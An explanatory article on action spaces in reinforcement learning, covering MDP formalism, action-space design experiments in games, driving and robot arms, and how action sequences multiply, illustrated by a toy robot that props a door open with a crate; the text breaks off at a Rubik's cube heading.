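# Action spaces in reinforcement learning and the unforeseen results of combining actions

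## What an action space is

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to make a series of decisions. The program (the agent) acts on something outside itself (the environment), receives a number that scores the result, and adjusts its behaviour to get higher scores. The agent's action space is the set of all actions it can choose from. These might be the legal moves in chess, the controller buttons in a video game, or the voltages that go to each motor in a robot arm. Designers normally choose this set before training starts, and the agent can affect its environment only through these actions.

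Even a small action space can have large consequences, because each action takes effect in an environment that earlier actions have already changed. During training, an agent sometimes finds a series of actions whose result its designers never imagined. Explaining precisely how this happens requires some vocabulary, much of which has an equivalent in control engineering, where the agent is called the "controller" and the environment the "plant".

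### Agents, policies and horizons

*Reinforcement Learning* (Sutton and Barto, 2018), probably the field's best-known textbook, describes the basic loop in its chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes*. At each time step $t$, the agent receives a description of the current situation, the state $S_t$, and picks an action $A_t$. One step later it receives a reward $R_{t+1}$, which is always a single number, and enters a new state $S_{t+1}$. A step does not have to last a fixed amount of time, and can be a moment of motor control or a whole turn in a board game.

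A primitive action is one that the environment carries out in a single step, such as one move or one button press. An action sequence is an ordered list of actions. The policy is the rule, usually learned, that the agent uses to pick its next action based on what it observes. Saying that an agent "chooses" an action means only that its policy outputs that action. Unlike a fixed sequence, a policy can respond to what has just happened, which matters when actions sometimes fail.

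The horizon is the number of steps over which the agent acts or over which its reward counts. Some tasks have a fixed length, some end when the agent reaches a particular state, and some go on indefinitely. What the agent tries to maximise is the return, the sum of the rewards still to come:

$$G_t = \sum_{k \ge 1} \gamma^{k-1} R_{t+k}$$

Here $k$ counts steps into the future, and the discount factor $\gamma$, a number from 0 to 1, reduces the weight of later rewards. The next reward counts in full, the one after it is multiplied by $\gamma$, the third by $\gamma^2$, and so on. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) gives an example with $\gamma = 0.99$, where a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 to an agent that takes 15 steps to reach it and 0.84 to one that takes 17. At $\gamma = 0$, only the next reward counts. Values between 0 and 1 act as a soft horizon. By Murphy's rule of thumb, $\gamma =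 0.95$ corresponds to an expected lifetime of about 20 steps, or two seconds if each step lasts a tenth of a second.

### The Markov decision process

Most of the theory rests on one mathematical object, the Markov decision process or MDP. Authors differ slightly on what to include. Bista (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, gives a version that suits tasks with a definite start and end, the tuple $(\mathcal{S}, \mathcal{A}, p, r, \rho_0, \gamma, T)$:

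- $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of states and $\mathcal{A}$ the action space. Where the available actions vary from state to state, $\mathcal{A}(s)$ stands for those available in state $s$.
- $p(s' \mid s, a)$ is the transition rule, the probability that the next state is $s'$ if the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$. In a deterministic environment one next state has probability 1 and the rest have probability 0.
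- $r$ is the reward function.
- $\rho_0$ gives the probability of starting in each state, $\gamma$ is the discount factor and $T$ is the horizon.

The Markov assumption is that the next state depends only on the present state and action. Sutton and Barto treat this as a requirement on how the designer describes the state, which must include everything about the past that affects the future. Bista gives the example of a single camera image, which usually fails this requirement because two identical images can be taken at different speeds, and the same action will then lead to different places.

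It helps to split the tuple in two, as *From Pixels to Digital Agents* (Luo, Luo and colleagues, 2026) does. The paper calls the states, actions and transition rule the environment proper, and the reward, starting point, discount and horizon the task. The same maze can be used for many tasks with different rewards, such as finding the exit, patrolling the corridors or avoiding traps.

### Forms of action space

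The simplest kind of action space is discrete, meaning that the agent picks one action per step from a finite list. *Taxi*, a small practice environment in the open-source library Gymnasium, has six actions: move south, move north, move east, move west, pick up a passenger, and drop off a passenger.

In a continuous action space, each action is one or more numbers, usually within limits. Sutton and Barto describe a bioreactor, a vat of nutrients and bacteria that produces useful chemicals, in which each action is a target temperature and a target stirring rate. The possible actions can't be written as a finite list, because there is always another temperature between any two.

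Some agents make several choices at once. *Fundamental Spaces*, a reference page for the Gymnasium library, gives the example of an old game controller. The arrow pad has five settings (four directions and nothing), and buttons A and B have two each. The agent picks one setting for each of the three parts at every step, so there are 5 × 2 × 2 = 20 combinations. A computer keyboard works the same way, with each key up or down, but has far more combinations. An action space can also mix types. *Action Space Shaping in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) represents a keyboard and mouse together as many up-or-down choices plus two continuous numbers, one for each axis of mouse movement.

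An action can also carry parameters. Hausknecht and Stone (2015), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning in Parameterized Action Space*, trained agents to play simulated soccer with four kinds of action. Dash and Kick each need a power from 0 to 100 and a direction in degrees; Turn and Tackle need only a direction. At every step the agent picks one of the four and fills in its numbers. Masson, Ranchod and Konidaris (2015), in *Reinforcement Learning with Parameterized Actions*, write the resulting space as

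$$\mathcal{A} = \bigcup_{a \in \mathcal{A}_d} \{(a, x) \mid x \in X_a\},$$

where $\mathcal{A}_d$ is the short list of kinds and $X_a$ the range of parameters for kind $a$. Their case for the extra structure is that a purely continuous space cannot express differences in kind, such as kicking as against running, while a purely discrete one gives up fine adjustment.

Finally, the set may depend on the state. Sutton and Barto's recycling robot collects empty cans in an office. With a low battery it can search, wait or recharge. With a high battery it can only search or wait, because its designers thought recharging would then be foolish and left it out:

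$$\mathcal{A}(\text{high}) = \{\text{search}, \text{wait}\}, \qquad \mathcal{A}(\text{low}) = \{\text{search}, \text{wait}, \text{recharge}\}.$$

Action masking achieves much the same effect by keeping one list of actions for all states and blocking particular actions in particular states. Gymnasium's *Action Masking in the Taxi Environment* masks attempts to drive through walls or to pick up a passenger who is somewhere else. Without the mask, the agent can still issue those commands, but the taxi stays put and the agent loses points.

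Luo and colleagues use the term much more broadly, for any mechanism by which an agent can influence the system's future, including generated text and software calls. Counting text and software calls as actions is harmless, but defining actions by their influence is riskier because it blurs the distinction between what the agent can select and what follows from the selection.

### An action is only an input

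Mathematically, an action is just a symbol that the agent passes to the environment, and the transition rule $p$ determines the result. Sutton and Barto place the boundary between agent and environment closer to the agent than most people would expect. They normally count a robot's motors and linkages as part of the environment, because the agent can send them commands but cannot change them at will. The boundary marks the limit of the agent's absolute control, not the limit of its knowledge.

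The same action can have different effects. In Gymnasium's *Frozen Lake*, a player crosses a slippery grid with four actions: left, down, right and up. By default, "left" moves the player left, up or down, each with probability 1/3. If a programmer switches the slipperiness off, "left" always moves the player left, but the action space stays the same. The taxi has a similar setting for rain, under which a move command works as intended 80% of the time and sends the cab to one side or the other the remaining 20%. Effects can vary even without randomness, as in the soccer simulator, where a dash carries a player faster forwards than sideways or backwards.

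To work out what an agent can bring about, one needs the transition rule as well as the list of actions, and has to apply the rule over more than one step.

### The storeroom

In a small invented world, five cells numbered 1 to 5 lie in a row. Cell 5 is a storeroom, and a door separates it from cell 4. Cell 2 has a pressure plate in its floor, and the door is open only while the robot or a resting crate is on the plate. The robot starts in cell 3 and the crate in cell 1.

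The robot has four actions: left, right, pick up and put down. Left and right move it one cell. Pick up works if the robot is in the same cell as the crate, and put down leaves the crate in the robot's current cell. The robot can also walk past the crate. Nothing changes if the robot tries an action it cannot carry out, such as walking into a closed door or putting down a crate it does not have.

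Suppose the designer wants to keep the robot out of the storeroom. The designer reasons that the door opens when the robot stands on the plate, that the plate is in cell 2, and that a robot in cell 2 cannot also be at the door. By the time the robot has walked to cell 4 the door will have closed. Eight actions defeat this:

| Step | Action | Robot | Crate | Door |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | cell 3 | cell 1 | closed |
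| 1 | left | cell 2 | cell 1 | open |
| 2 | left | cell 1 | cell 1 | closed |
| 3 | pick up | cell 1 | with the robot | closed |
| 4 | right | cell 2 | with the robot | open |
| 5 | put down | cell 2 | cell 2 | open |
| 6 | right | cell 3 | cell 2 | open |
| 7 | right | cell 4 | cell 2 | open |
| 8 | right | cell 5 | cell 2 | open |

The fifth action, putting the crate down, causes the damage. It looks minor because the door is open both before and after it, but the door now stays open wherever the robot stands.

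The designer was right that a robot on the plate cannot be at the door, but wrongly assumed, without saying so, that only the robot would ever hold the plate down. Reading the action space more carefully would not have exposed this mistake, since none of the four actions is "open the door" or "prop the door open". If the plate did not respond to crates, the action space would be the same, but the robot could never reach the storeroom.

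In this example, the state has to record the crate's position as well as the robot's. The robot's position alone would not satisfy the Markov assumption, because "right" from cell 4 sometimes moves the robot into the storeroom and sometimes does nothing.

### Possible, chosen, foreseen

People who hear a story like this one tend to ask something like "could that happen?". That combines three questions, which have different answers and require different evidence.

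Whether the sequence is possible depends on the action space, the transition rule, the starting state and the horizon. The table shows that it is possible in the storeroom. The robot needs at least eight actions: two moves to reach the crate, one action to lift it, one move to carry it to the plate, one action to put it down and three moves to reach cell 5. The storeroom is therefore safe only if the horizon is seven steps or fewer. If actions are unreliable, the sequence succeeds only with some probability. Suppose each move command works 80% of the time and otherwise leaves the robot where it is, while lifting and putting down always work. All six moves in the fixed list of eight actions must succeed, so the robot gets in with probability $0.8^6$, about 26%. A policy that observes the state and repeats any failed move will do better, given a few more steps.

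Whether the agent will find the sequence and choose it also depends on the reward and the training method. A robot rewarded only for leaving the crate in cell 4 has no incentive to enter the storeroom, although it could. If it is rewarded only for entering, it must stumble on all the necessary actions before it receives any reward. Hausknecht and Stone had this problem in simulated soccer. Scoring was possible, but an agent acting at random was so unlikely to score that a reward for goals alone gave it nothing to learn from, so they added rewards for approaching the ball and for moving it towards the goal. An agent may also find a sequence but not choose it, because other behaviour earns more reward.

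Whether a sequence of actions is unforeseen depends on what the designers expected, which no symbol in the MDP represents. In the designer's version of the five cells, the eight actions form an unforeseen sequence, meaning one that the environment allows but whose result the designers had not expected. If a colleague had pointed out the trick the day before, the sequence would no longer have been unforeseen, even with the same robot, crate and door. The same five cells could also be a level in a puzzle game whose author put the crate there so that players would drag it onto the plate. The same eight actions would be possible, and an agent that gets points for reaching cell 5 would have the same reason to take them, but they would be the intended solution.

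One successful run is enough to show that a sequence is possible. If the robot never enters cell 5 in a thousand training runs, that mostly shows how the training method behaves under that reward, and the robot might still enter the cell with a different reward or a longer search. The usual evidence of whether a result surprised the designer is what the designer wrote down beforehand, if anything, because a trick like the crate on the plate looks obvious once somebody has pointed it out.

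## How designers choose an agent's actions

The storeroom robot's imaginary designer thought four actions were enough, but real designers often start with far more. The version of the shooting game *Doom* that researchers use for training has 38 buttons and five continuous controls. An agent that can press any combination of the buttons has $2^{38}$ choices at every step, about 275 billion, so designers usually shorten the list before training. *Action Space Shaping in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, by Anssi Kanervisto, Christian Scheller and Ville Hautamäki, was an early attempt to test whether such changes help. All the top entrants in the *Doom* and *Minecraft* competitions they looked at had changed the action space, mostly based on intuition.

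### Removing, merging, discretising and masking

The simplest change is to remove actions. *Minecraft* entrants often dropped "sneak", which the task didn't need, and "backward", because an untrained agent acts more or less at random, and one that can move both forward and backward mostly jitters on the spot. Some held "attack" down permanently, which removed a choice and helped their agents gather resources. An agent with fewer actions has less to try, so it finds useful behaviour sooner, but it can no longer do anything that depends on a removed action.

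Removing one action can also make another useless, so a designer can't judge the actions one at a time. Jain, Kosaka and colleagues (2022), in *Know Your Action Set*, give the example of hanging a picture, where placing a nail is a good first step only if a hammer is available later. Likewise, a storeroom robot without "put down" could pick up the crate but couldn't deliver it.

When an agent sets several controls at once, designers can merge the separate choices into a single list of combinations, the format some learning algorithms require. Eight on-off buttons, for example, become 256 actions. Each extra button doubles the list, so designers usually limit how many buttons the agent can press together or pick the allowed combinations by hand.

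A complete merge doesn't change what the agent can do, but leaving out some combinations can. Suppose the storeroom robot could move and then use its gripper within a single step. Its route into the storeroom would take six steps instead of eight, because it would no longer need separate steps to lift the crate and put it down. If the merged list allowed only one control per step, the route would take eight steps again.

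Discretising replaces a continuous control with a few fixed settings. For example, the agent might turn left or right at a fixed rate, or not turn, instead of moving a mouse freely. If the designer sets the rate too high, the agent can't aim at a target that falls between one step and the next, and if the rate is too low, turning round takes many steps.

Limiting an agent's choices can help a great deal when data are scarce. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Ranking Utility Tuning in the Ad Recommender System* (2025) describes an agent meant to set the numbers that determine how Pinterest ranks advertisements. Training failed to converge when the agent could pick any positive values. Pinterest's engineers then allowed $m$ evenly spaced values for each of $n$ numbers, which makes $m^n$ combinations (100,000 for ten values and five numbers). They reduced the number of combinations further by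 grouping related numbers.

Masking does no harm if it hides only actions with no effect, as in the taxi example, and it saves the agent wasted attempts. But a mask can also hide actions that would have worked, which limits what the agent can do in those states. In *Action Space Reduction Strategies for Reinforcement Learning in Autonomous Driving*, Delavari, Khanzada and Kwon (2025) explain why they masked actions instead of giving their agent a new short list at each step. With a new list, action 0 might mean "steer to −0.2" at one step and "steer to 0.3" at the next, so the agent could not learn what action 0 does.

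Designers sometimes add actions too, such as options, which package a sequence of actions as a single choice. They may also remove actions for safety, but the experiments below are about learning.

### Tests in video games

Kanervisto and colleagues trained agents with different versions of the action space in a toy environment and four kinds of game, and compared how quickly and how far the scores rose.

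| Environment | Change to the action space | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Get-To-Goal, a toy task of reaching a target on a flat field | Add backward and sideways moves to turn-and-drive controls | Slower learning |
| Atari, six games | Offer all 18 joystick actions, needed or not | Little difference on average, but better scores in *Enduro* |
| *Doom*, three scenarios | Add more movement buttons | Better scores in the harder scenarios |
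| *Doom*, three scenarios | Replace turning buttons with a continuous mouse | Learning only in the easiest scenario |
| Obstacle Tower, a 3D platform game | Add a backward move | Slower learning |
| *StarCraft II*, four mini-games | Mask unavailable commands, then also remove unneeded ones | Both changes helped in two mini-games and made no difference in the other two |

The strongest case for cutting actions comes from *StarCraft II*. It has hundreds of basic commands, and details such as screen coordinates can bring the number of possible combinations into the millions or billions. In a mini-game about producing as many soldiers as possible, masking was crucial for learning anything, and removing unneeded commands then raised the final score considerably. In a mini-game about gathering resources, the shorter list of commands improved even the random play at the start of training, presumably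 because random choices hit useful commands more often. Cutting didn't matter in two mini-games, both about steering a few soldiers around.

In *Doom*, by contrast, extra movement actions helped. The smallest set had only "forward" and "turn left", plus "attack" where there was something to fight. That is enough in principle, since an agent that keeps turning left will eventually face any direction, but agents with more movement buttons did better at collecting medical kits in a maze and at fighting. The larger sets that did well included "backward", which slowed learning in Obstacle Tower.

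The *Enduro* result is odd because the extra joystick actions gave the agent no new abilities. One possible explanation is that duplicate actions change how often a randomly acting agent produces each effect, but the experiment did not test this.

Merging had no clear benefit. In the toy task, agents with separate controls coped better as the number of actions grew. Continuous control was the slowest to learn there with one software library, but with another it beat the turn-and-drive controls, so part of the difficulty lies in the implementation. (At one point the paper takes the toy task as a sign that removing actions can hurt, although its own curves show agents learning faster with fewer.)

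Kanervisto and colleagues advise designers to start with only the necessary actions, discretise the continuous ones and avoid merging actions. If the agent learns, they can then put actions back to improve its performance. Putting actions back is important because all these comparisons stopped after limited training, and a large action set that is behind at that point might overtake a small one later.

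### Smaller sets for driving and balancing

More recent experiments test which small set to choose. Delavari and colleagues trained a simulated car whose full action set combined 11 steering positions, from −0.5 to 0.5 in increments of 0.1, with throttle on or off. They compared this set with several smaller ones. The table shows how many training steps each version needed to reach 60% of the best reward any version achieved, and the share of test drives that reached the goal.

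| Steering choices | Training steps | Straight | One turn | Several turns | Full training route |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 11 positions | 1.88 million | 50% | 75% | 50% | 100% |
| Only the 5 central positions | 1.41 million | 75% | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| 11 positions, masked to those within 2 notches of the current one | 2.75 million | 100% | 25% | 50% | 100% |
| Relative: turn the wheel by up to 2 notches | 1.02 million | 100% | 70% | 50% | 80% |

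With the five central positions, the car can never steer beyond 0.2. With the masked or relative set, it can reach every position but needs three steps to get from straight ahead to 0.5. These two sets allow almost the same wheel movements, yet the relative version reached the target more than twice as fast, so how the designer describes the actions matters as well as what they allow.

Two sets that cut the steering positions further, to only three, did poorly in training, and the researchers left them out of the road tests. Those tests had only five drives on each route, so the relative version's 80% success rate on the full route means it failed once.

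Zhou and Mannor (2025), in *Representative Action Selection for Large Action Space*, choose the set by calculation. They compare the problem to running a pharmacy that can't stock every drug and has to decide what to keep before it knows who will come in. Let $Q^*(s,a)$ be the return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting as well as possible afterwards. The cost of having only the small set $\mathcal{A}(s)$ in that state is the regret:

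$$\text{Regret}(s) = \max_{a \in \mathcal{A}_{\text{full}}(s)} Q^*(s,a) - \max_{b \in \mathcal{A}(s)} Q^*(s,b)$$

The regret is zero if the small set still contains a best action. Zhou and Mannor prove that the total loss from any starting state is at most the largest regret in any state, divided by $1-\gamma$. With a discount factor $\gamma$ of 0.99, this bound is 100 times the largest regret, so small losses at each step can add up to a large one.

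To build the set, they draw $K$ sample environments at random, solve each one with every action available, and keep the best action for each state. They tested this on cart-pole, a standard task in which the agent pushes a cart back and forth to keep a pole upright. The full set had 501 forces, evenly spaced from −100 to 100. The samples differed in gravity and in the pole's length and mass, and $K$ ranged from 3 to 20, so the agent could choose among at most 20 forces in any state. On newly drawn environments, agents with the small sets earned nearly the same reward as agents with all 501 forces, trained faster, and varied less from run to run.

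Someone must first solve the sample environments with all 501 forces, so the method saves work overall only if many similar environments follow. It can also miss rare cases. If a kind of environment makes up a share $p$ of the total, all $K$ samples miss it with probability $(1-p)^K$. For a kind that makes up 5% of cases, 20 samples miss it about 36% of the time, and the chosen set may then lack the forces needed in those environments.

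### Robot arms

On a robot, the designer also chooses what kind of quantity the agent commands. Motors move an arm by applying torque, a twisting force, at each joint. The agent can command torques directly, or it can ask for a joint angle or speed and leave a fixed program, the controller, to work out the torque. Azimi, Farrahi and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning for Vision-based Robotic Manipulation*, give the usual rules for a position command and a velocity command:

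$$\tau = K_p(q' - q) - K_v v \qquad\text{and}\qquad \tau = K_v(v' - v)$$

Here $\tau$ is the torque, $q$ and $v$ are the joint's actual angle and speed, and $q'$ and $v'$ are the agent's targets for them. The constants $K_p$ and $K_v$ set how strongly the controller reacts. Under position control, the motor pushes harder the further the joint is from its target, and a braking term holds the joint back as it speeds up. According to the survey *Physical AI* (2026), position control leaves the physics of the movement to the controller, while velocity and torque control leave more of it for the policy to learn.

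The action space that is easiest to learn does not always work best after training. In earlier studies that Azimi and colleagues review, torque control gave better results than position control on four-legged robots and transferred better from simulation to real two-legged ones, but it needed more training data. With their own robot arm, torque control was harder to train and unstable in simulation, so they concentrated on four other action spaces, which used joint speeds, changes in joint angle, hand speeds, and changes in the hand's position and orientation.

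In simulation, all four versions learned to pick up a block, with success rates of 98% to 100%. Each then made 12 attempts on the real arm. Both joint-based versions succeeded every time, the version that commanded changes in the hand's position and orientation succeeded five times, and the hand-speed version never succeeded. Azimi and colleagues suggest that the failures came from inverse kinematics, the calculation that turns a desired hand position into joint angles. Small differences between the simulated and the real arm distort the result, and in some postures the calculation produces abrupt movements that real motors can't easily follow.

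In *Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning* (2026), however, training went substantially worse with joint commands than with hand commands. The controller converted hand targets directly into torques, and the researchers got worse results when they used inverse kinematics followed by a joint controller. This finding may be compatible with the earlier one favoring joint commands, since inverse kinematics caused trouble in both. *Demystifying Action Space Design for Robotic Manipulation Policies* (2026) describes a field with no consensus on best practice.

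Action spaces with the same name can differ enough to change whether training succeeds. In *Same Label, Different Interface*, Sangwan and Zhang (2026) trained simulated arms to insert a peg, mesh gears and thread a nut, using two versions of what a paper would call "joint position control". In one, the policy could command each joint to move at most about 2 degrees per decision. In the other, the limit was 67 to 105 times as large. They trained ten policies per task with each version. With the small limit, 10, 10 and 6 policies on the three tasks succeeded in at least half of their test runs, while none did with the large limit. The large limit was deliberately extreme, and in a smaller check on the peg task, halving or doubling the 2-degree limit did no harm.

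### Doing without the designer's guess

A narrow set of actions is easier to learn and inspect. A person can check what each of the simulated car's 22 actions does, but can't do the same for 275 billion button combinations. Even so, checking each action may not reveal what the actions do together, as the storeroom's four actions showed. A narrow set also commits the designer to a guess about what the agent will need before the agent has tried anything. A bad guess can be hard to spot, because an agent that lacks an important action scores badly, and the low score could equally come from its reward, its observations or its learning algorithm.

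Designers can instead take the list of actions from the environment's own code. In *Automatic Action Space Specification for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Games*, Volokh and Halfond trace every path through the part of a game's program that handles the player's input. Each path becomes an action, and conditions in the code, such as "jump only if on the ground", become the mask. In six of the seven games they tested, agents trained with PPO, a widely used learning algorithm, performed significantly better with these actions than with a generic list of 120 keyboard and mouse actions.

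The automatic sets mostly did about as well as sets that the researchers had written by hand. In a remake of *Super Mario Bros*, the automatic set scored more than three times as high as the hand-made one. It had 157 actions, though only about 11 were valid at a typical moment, and the hand-made set had 12. Which set does better depends partly on the learning algorithm. With another algorithm, deep Q-learning, the hand-made sets scored higher in three games, and in a *Pac-Man* remake they scored more than twice as high.

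Hou, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergence of Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning*, go further and give the agent no list of actions. Their system, YamRL, produces a string of bytes, units of data that each have 256 possible values. A decoder, the same for every task, turns the string into a value such as a whole number, a decimal or a list, or rejects it as malformed. The environment carries out the decoded value as an action or rejects it. After a rejection by either, the environment stays as it was, and the agent loses 0.1 points and tries again. Before training, all byte values are equally likely. Nobody tells the agent what type of value the environment accepts, how many numbers it needs or what range they must fall in.

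Hou and colleagues trained three agents separately on each of three tasks, then switched learning off and ran each agent 20 times.

| Task | What the environment accepts | Share accepted in training | Successes after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey: fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal | A whole-number command | 70.6% | 36 of 60 |
| Gridworld: cross an 8 × 8 grid | A list of two numbers | About 1.0% | 50 of 60 |
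| CartPole: balance a pole for 500 steps | One decimal number, a force of up to a million newtons either way | 57.9% | 29 of 60 |

The agents greatly narrowed their own choices. In the successful DoorKey runs they used just seven different whole numbers, and in the successful CartPole runs they never pushed with more than about 32 newtons. In Gridworld they used 2,959 different pairs of numbers, but rounding in the environment turns many of these pairs into the same move.

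Gridworld had the lowest acceptance rate and the most successes, because a rejected string brought the agent a small penalty but left it where it was on the grid. Each agent produced more than 560,000 strings in training, of which about 4,500 to 7,500 were accepted. CartPole also pauses while the agent searches for a valid force, whereas a real pole would fall over. The environment's designer still decides which inputs are valid and what they do, so YamRL can discover the accepted commands but cannot add to them.

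Hou and colleagues did not test whether a trained agent can transfer to a different environment. They also did not train a comparison agent with the usual list of actions, so it is unknown how much harder learning becomes when the agent must discover the list. YamRL also limits each action to 64 bytes, which is too few for a long text or a large table of numbers. Raising the limit would give the agent more strings to search.

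## How action sequences multiply and what they can reach

An agent takes actions one after another, and even a short list of actions soon produces more possible sequences than a person could read.

### The counting formulas

Suppose an agent has $|\mathcal{A}|$ actions and takes $T$ steps. It has $|\mathcal{A}|$ choices at the first step and, after each of those, $|\mathcal{A}|$ choices at the second. Every further step multiplies the total by $|\mathcal{A}|$ again, so the number of sequences is

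$$N = |\mathcal{A}|^T.$$

The storeroom robot has $4^8 = 65{,}536$ sequences of eight actions. Counting the shorter ones as well raises the total only to 87,381, because three quarters of all sequences up to a given length have the full length. (If some actions are unavailable in some states, the formula gives an upper limit.)

The horizon is the exponent in this count, so it usually matters more than the number of actions. Doubling the robot's steps from eight to 16 squares the count, to about 4.3 billion. Keeping eight steps but doubling the actions from four to eight raises the count only 256-fold, to about 16.8 million.

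The same multiplication happens within a single step when an agent sets several controls at once. With $d$ controls and $K$ settings for each, there are $K^d$ combinations. *Continuous control with deep reinforcement learning* (2015) gives the example of an arm with seven joints, like a human arm. With only three settings per joint (push one way, push the other way, do nothing), the arm has $3^7 = 2{,}187$ possible actions per step. Over ten steps, it has $3^{70}$ possible sequences, a number with 34 digits.

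When controls have different numbers of settings, multiplying those numbers together gives the number of possible combinations. *Advancing Safe Mechanical Ventilation Using Offline RL With Hybrid Actions* (2025) describes an agent that adjusts six controls on a hospital ventilator, which have 26,880 possible combinations. The researchers restricted the agent to the 1,870 combinations that appear in the clinical records it learns from. Even with this restriction, three decisions in a row allow 6.5 billion sequences.

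Setting several controls at once and taking several steps in a row look alike mathematically. *Reinforcement Learning with Discrete Diffusion Policies for Combinatorial Action Spaces* (2025) uses the same expression, $\mathcal{A}^K$, for a series of $K$ primitive actions that an agent picks as a single option and for the simultaneous actions of $K$ agents. In a series, however, the environment changes between actions.

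An agent can learn a task even when the number of possible actions is huge. *Distributions as Actions* (2025) reports tests on a simulated humanoid robot with 17 controls, each divided into seven settings, which makes about 233 trillion combinations per step. Deep Q-learning could not run because it has to compare every action. PPO does not have to, and across the 20 tasks tested it did about as well with the divided controls as with the original continuous ones.

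### A billion actions, most of them duplicates

MineDojo is a research platform built on *Minecraft*, a game about gathering materials and building with them. According to MineDojo's *Action Space*, a page of its documentation, the agent fills in eight parts at every step:

| Part of the action | Settings |
|---|---|
| Forward, back or neither | 3 |
| Left, right or neither | 3 |
| Jump, sneak, sprint or none of these | 4 |
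| Tilt the view, from −180° to 180° | 25 |
| Turn the view, from −180° to 180° | 25 |
| Do nothing, use, drop, attack, craft, equip, place or destroy | 8 |
| Which item to craft | 244 |
| Which inventory slot to equip, place or destroy | 36 |

The product is 1,581,120,000 combinations per step. Most are duplicates, because the last two parts, the item and the slot, often do nothing. If the agent attacks, for example, neither has any effect, so 244 × 36 = 8,784 different settings all produce the same attack.

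The last three parts allow 356 distinct choices: four actions that need no further detail, 244 choices for crafting, and 36 each for equipping, placing and destroying. The nominal count is 8 × 244 × 36 = 70,272, which is almost 200 times too high. Multiplying the 356 choices by the 22,500 ways to move and look around gives about 8 million distinct actions.

Even 8 million overstates the number of usable actions, since an agent with an empty inventory cannot craft or place anything. *MineDojo* (2022), the paper that introduced the platform, notes that an agent can choose the parts of an action in order, with each choice depending on the earlier ones, so it never has to pick an item when it attacks.

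### Different sequences, same result

Sequences contain duplicates too. Johnstone, Ferret and colleagues (2021), in *More Efficient Exploration with Symbolic Priors on Action Sequence Equivalences*, call two sequences equivalent at a state if both lead from it to the same final state. If $T(s, w)$ is the state that follows when the agent carries out the sequence $w$ from state $s$, then $v$ and $w$ are equivalent at $s$ when

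$$T(s, v) = T(s, w).$$

Two action sequences are equivalent in the environment as a whole if they have the same result from every state $s$. For instance, if an agent turns in quarter circles, two left turns always have the same result as two right turns.

Some action sequences are equivalent from certain states but not from others. From cell 3 of the storeroom world, with the crate in cell 1, "left, right" and "right, left" both bring the robot back to cell 3. From cell 1, "left, right" takes the robot to cell 2, because the wall blocks the first move, while "right, left" returns it to cell 1.

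Many action sequences can end in the same state. On an endless square grid, an agent that moves one square up, down, left or right at each step has $4^{20}$ possible 20-step sequences, about 1.1 trillion, but they end on only 441 squares.

The number 441 comes from a change of coordinates. Let the agent's position be $(x, y)$ and track $u = x + y$ and $v = x - y$ instead. Every move changes both $u$ and $v$ by exactly 1, up or down, and the four moves cover the four possible combinations. After $T$ steps, $u$ can be any of the $T+1$ values $-T, -T+2, \dots, T$. The same goes for $v$, independently of $u$. So the agent can be on any of $(T+1)^2$ squares, which is $21^2 = 441$ after 20 steps. (If it may also stop early, it has 841 squares to choose from.)

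The sequences are spread very unevenly over these squares. About 34 billion of them lead back to the starting square, but only one, "right" 20 times, ends 20 squares to the right. *Variational Information Maximisation for Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (2015) states more generally that an agent choosing actions uniformly at random will not end up in all states equally often, unless every sequence leads somewhere different.

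So the number worth knowing is usually the number of outcomes. Ji, Levine and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Empowerment*, define the states reachable in exactly $H$ steps from state $s$, in a deterministic environment, as

$$\mathcal{R}_H(s) = \{s' \in \mathcal{S} : \text{some sequence in } \mathcal{A}^H \text{ leads from } s \text{ to } s'\}.$$

The reachable set without a time limit contains these states for every $H$. Since each sequence has one outcome, the size of $\mathcal{R}_H(s)$ can't exceed the number of sequences, $|\mathcal{A}|^H$, or the number of states. The counting formula therefore gives only an upper bound on the size of $\mathcal{R}_H(s)$.

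Some researchers measure an agent's control over its future by the logarithm of the number of states it can reach, and they call this measure empowerment. *Empowerment* (2013) explains that in a deterministic world with finitely many states, the measure depends only on how many states the agent can reach and tell apart. On the grid, specifying a 20-step sequence takes 40 bits, but specifying the final square takes only about 8.8.

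If actions sometimes fail, the reachable set still lists what can happen, but not how likely each outcome is.

### The storeroom's 21 configurations

The storeroom world is small enough to work out completely. The robot can be in any of five cells, and the crate can be in any of five cells or in the robot's grip, so there are 5 × 6 = 30 conceivable configurations. The door doesn't add any, because the positions of the robot and crate determine whether it is open.

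To enter cell 5, the robot has to step right from cell 4 while the door is open. A robot in cell 4 is not on the plate, so the crate must be on the plate, in cell 2, to hold the door open. The robot therefore enters empty-handed, and it can't move the crate from inside the storeroom. Only one of the six configurations with the robot in cell 5 can occur.

The crate moves only when the robot carries it, and the robot never carries it through the door. That also excludes the four configurations with the crate in cell 5 and the robot in another cell. This leaves 30 − 5 − 4 = 21 configurations, and the robot can reach all of them. Sixteen have the robot and the resting crate in the first four cells, four have the robot carrying the crate there, and the last has the robot in the storeroom.

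The time limit also affects how many configurations the robot can reach. It can reach eight within five steps, 19 within eight steps and all 21 within ten. The two that take longest have the crate in cell 4 and the robot back in cell 1 or 2.

The 65,536 eight-step sequences therefore have only 19 different results. In 58,499 of the sequences, the crate ends up on the floor of cell 1, where it started. The most common result, reached by 19,448 sequences, is the robot standing in cell 4 outside a closed door. Only one sequence ends in the storeroom. A designer who sampled a few hundred sequences would almost certainly miss it, but could find it from the argument about the door without trying any.

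Small changes to this world show how loosely the two counts are connected:

| Change | Eight-step sequences | Reachable configurations, no time limit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 65,536 | 21 |
| Add a fifth action, "hop", that does the same as "right" | 390,625 | 21 |
| Make the plate respond only to the robot | 65,536 | 20 |
| Remove the door | 65,536 | 30 |
| Remove the action "put down" | 6,561 | 8 |

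Adding "hop" makes the list of sequences six times as long but has no effect on the world. Altering the plate or the door changes what the robot can do without changing the list. Removing "put down" has the largest effect in the table, so the choice of actions matters. That effect comes from what "put down" does under this world's rules, and a designer could not have predicted it from the length of the list.

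### Rubik's cube

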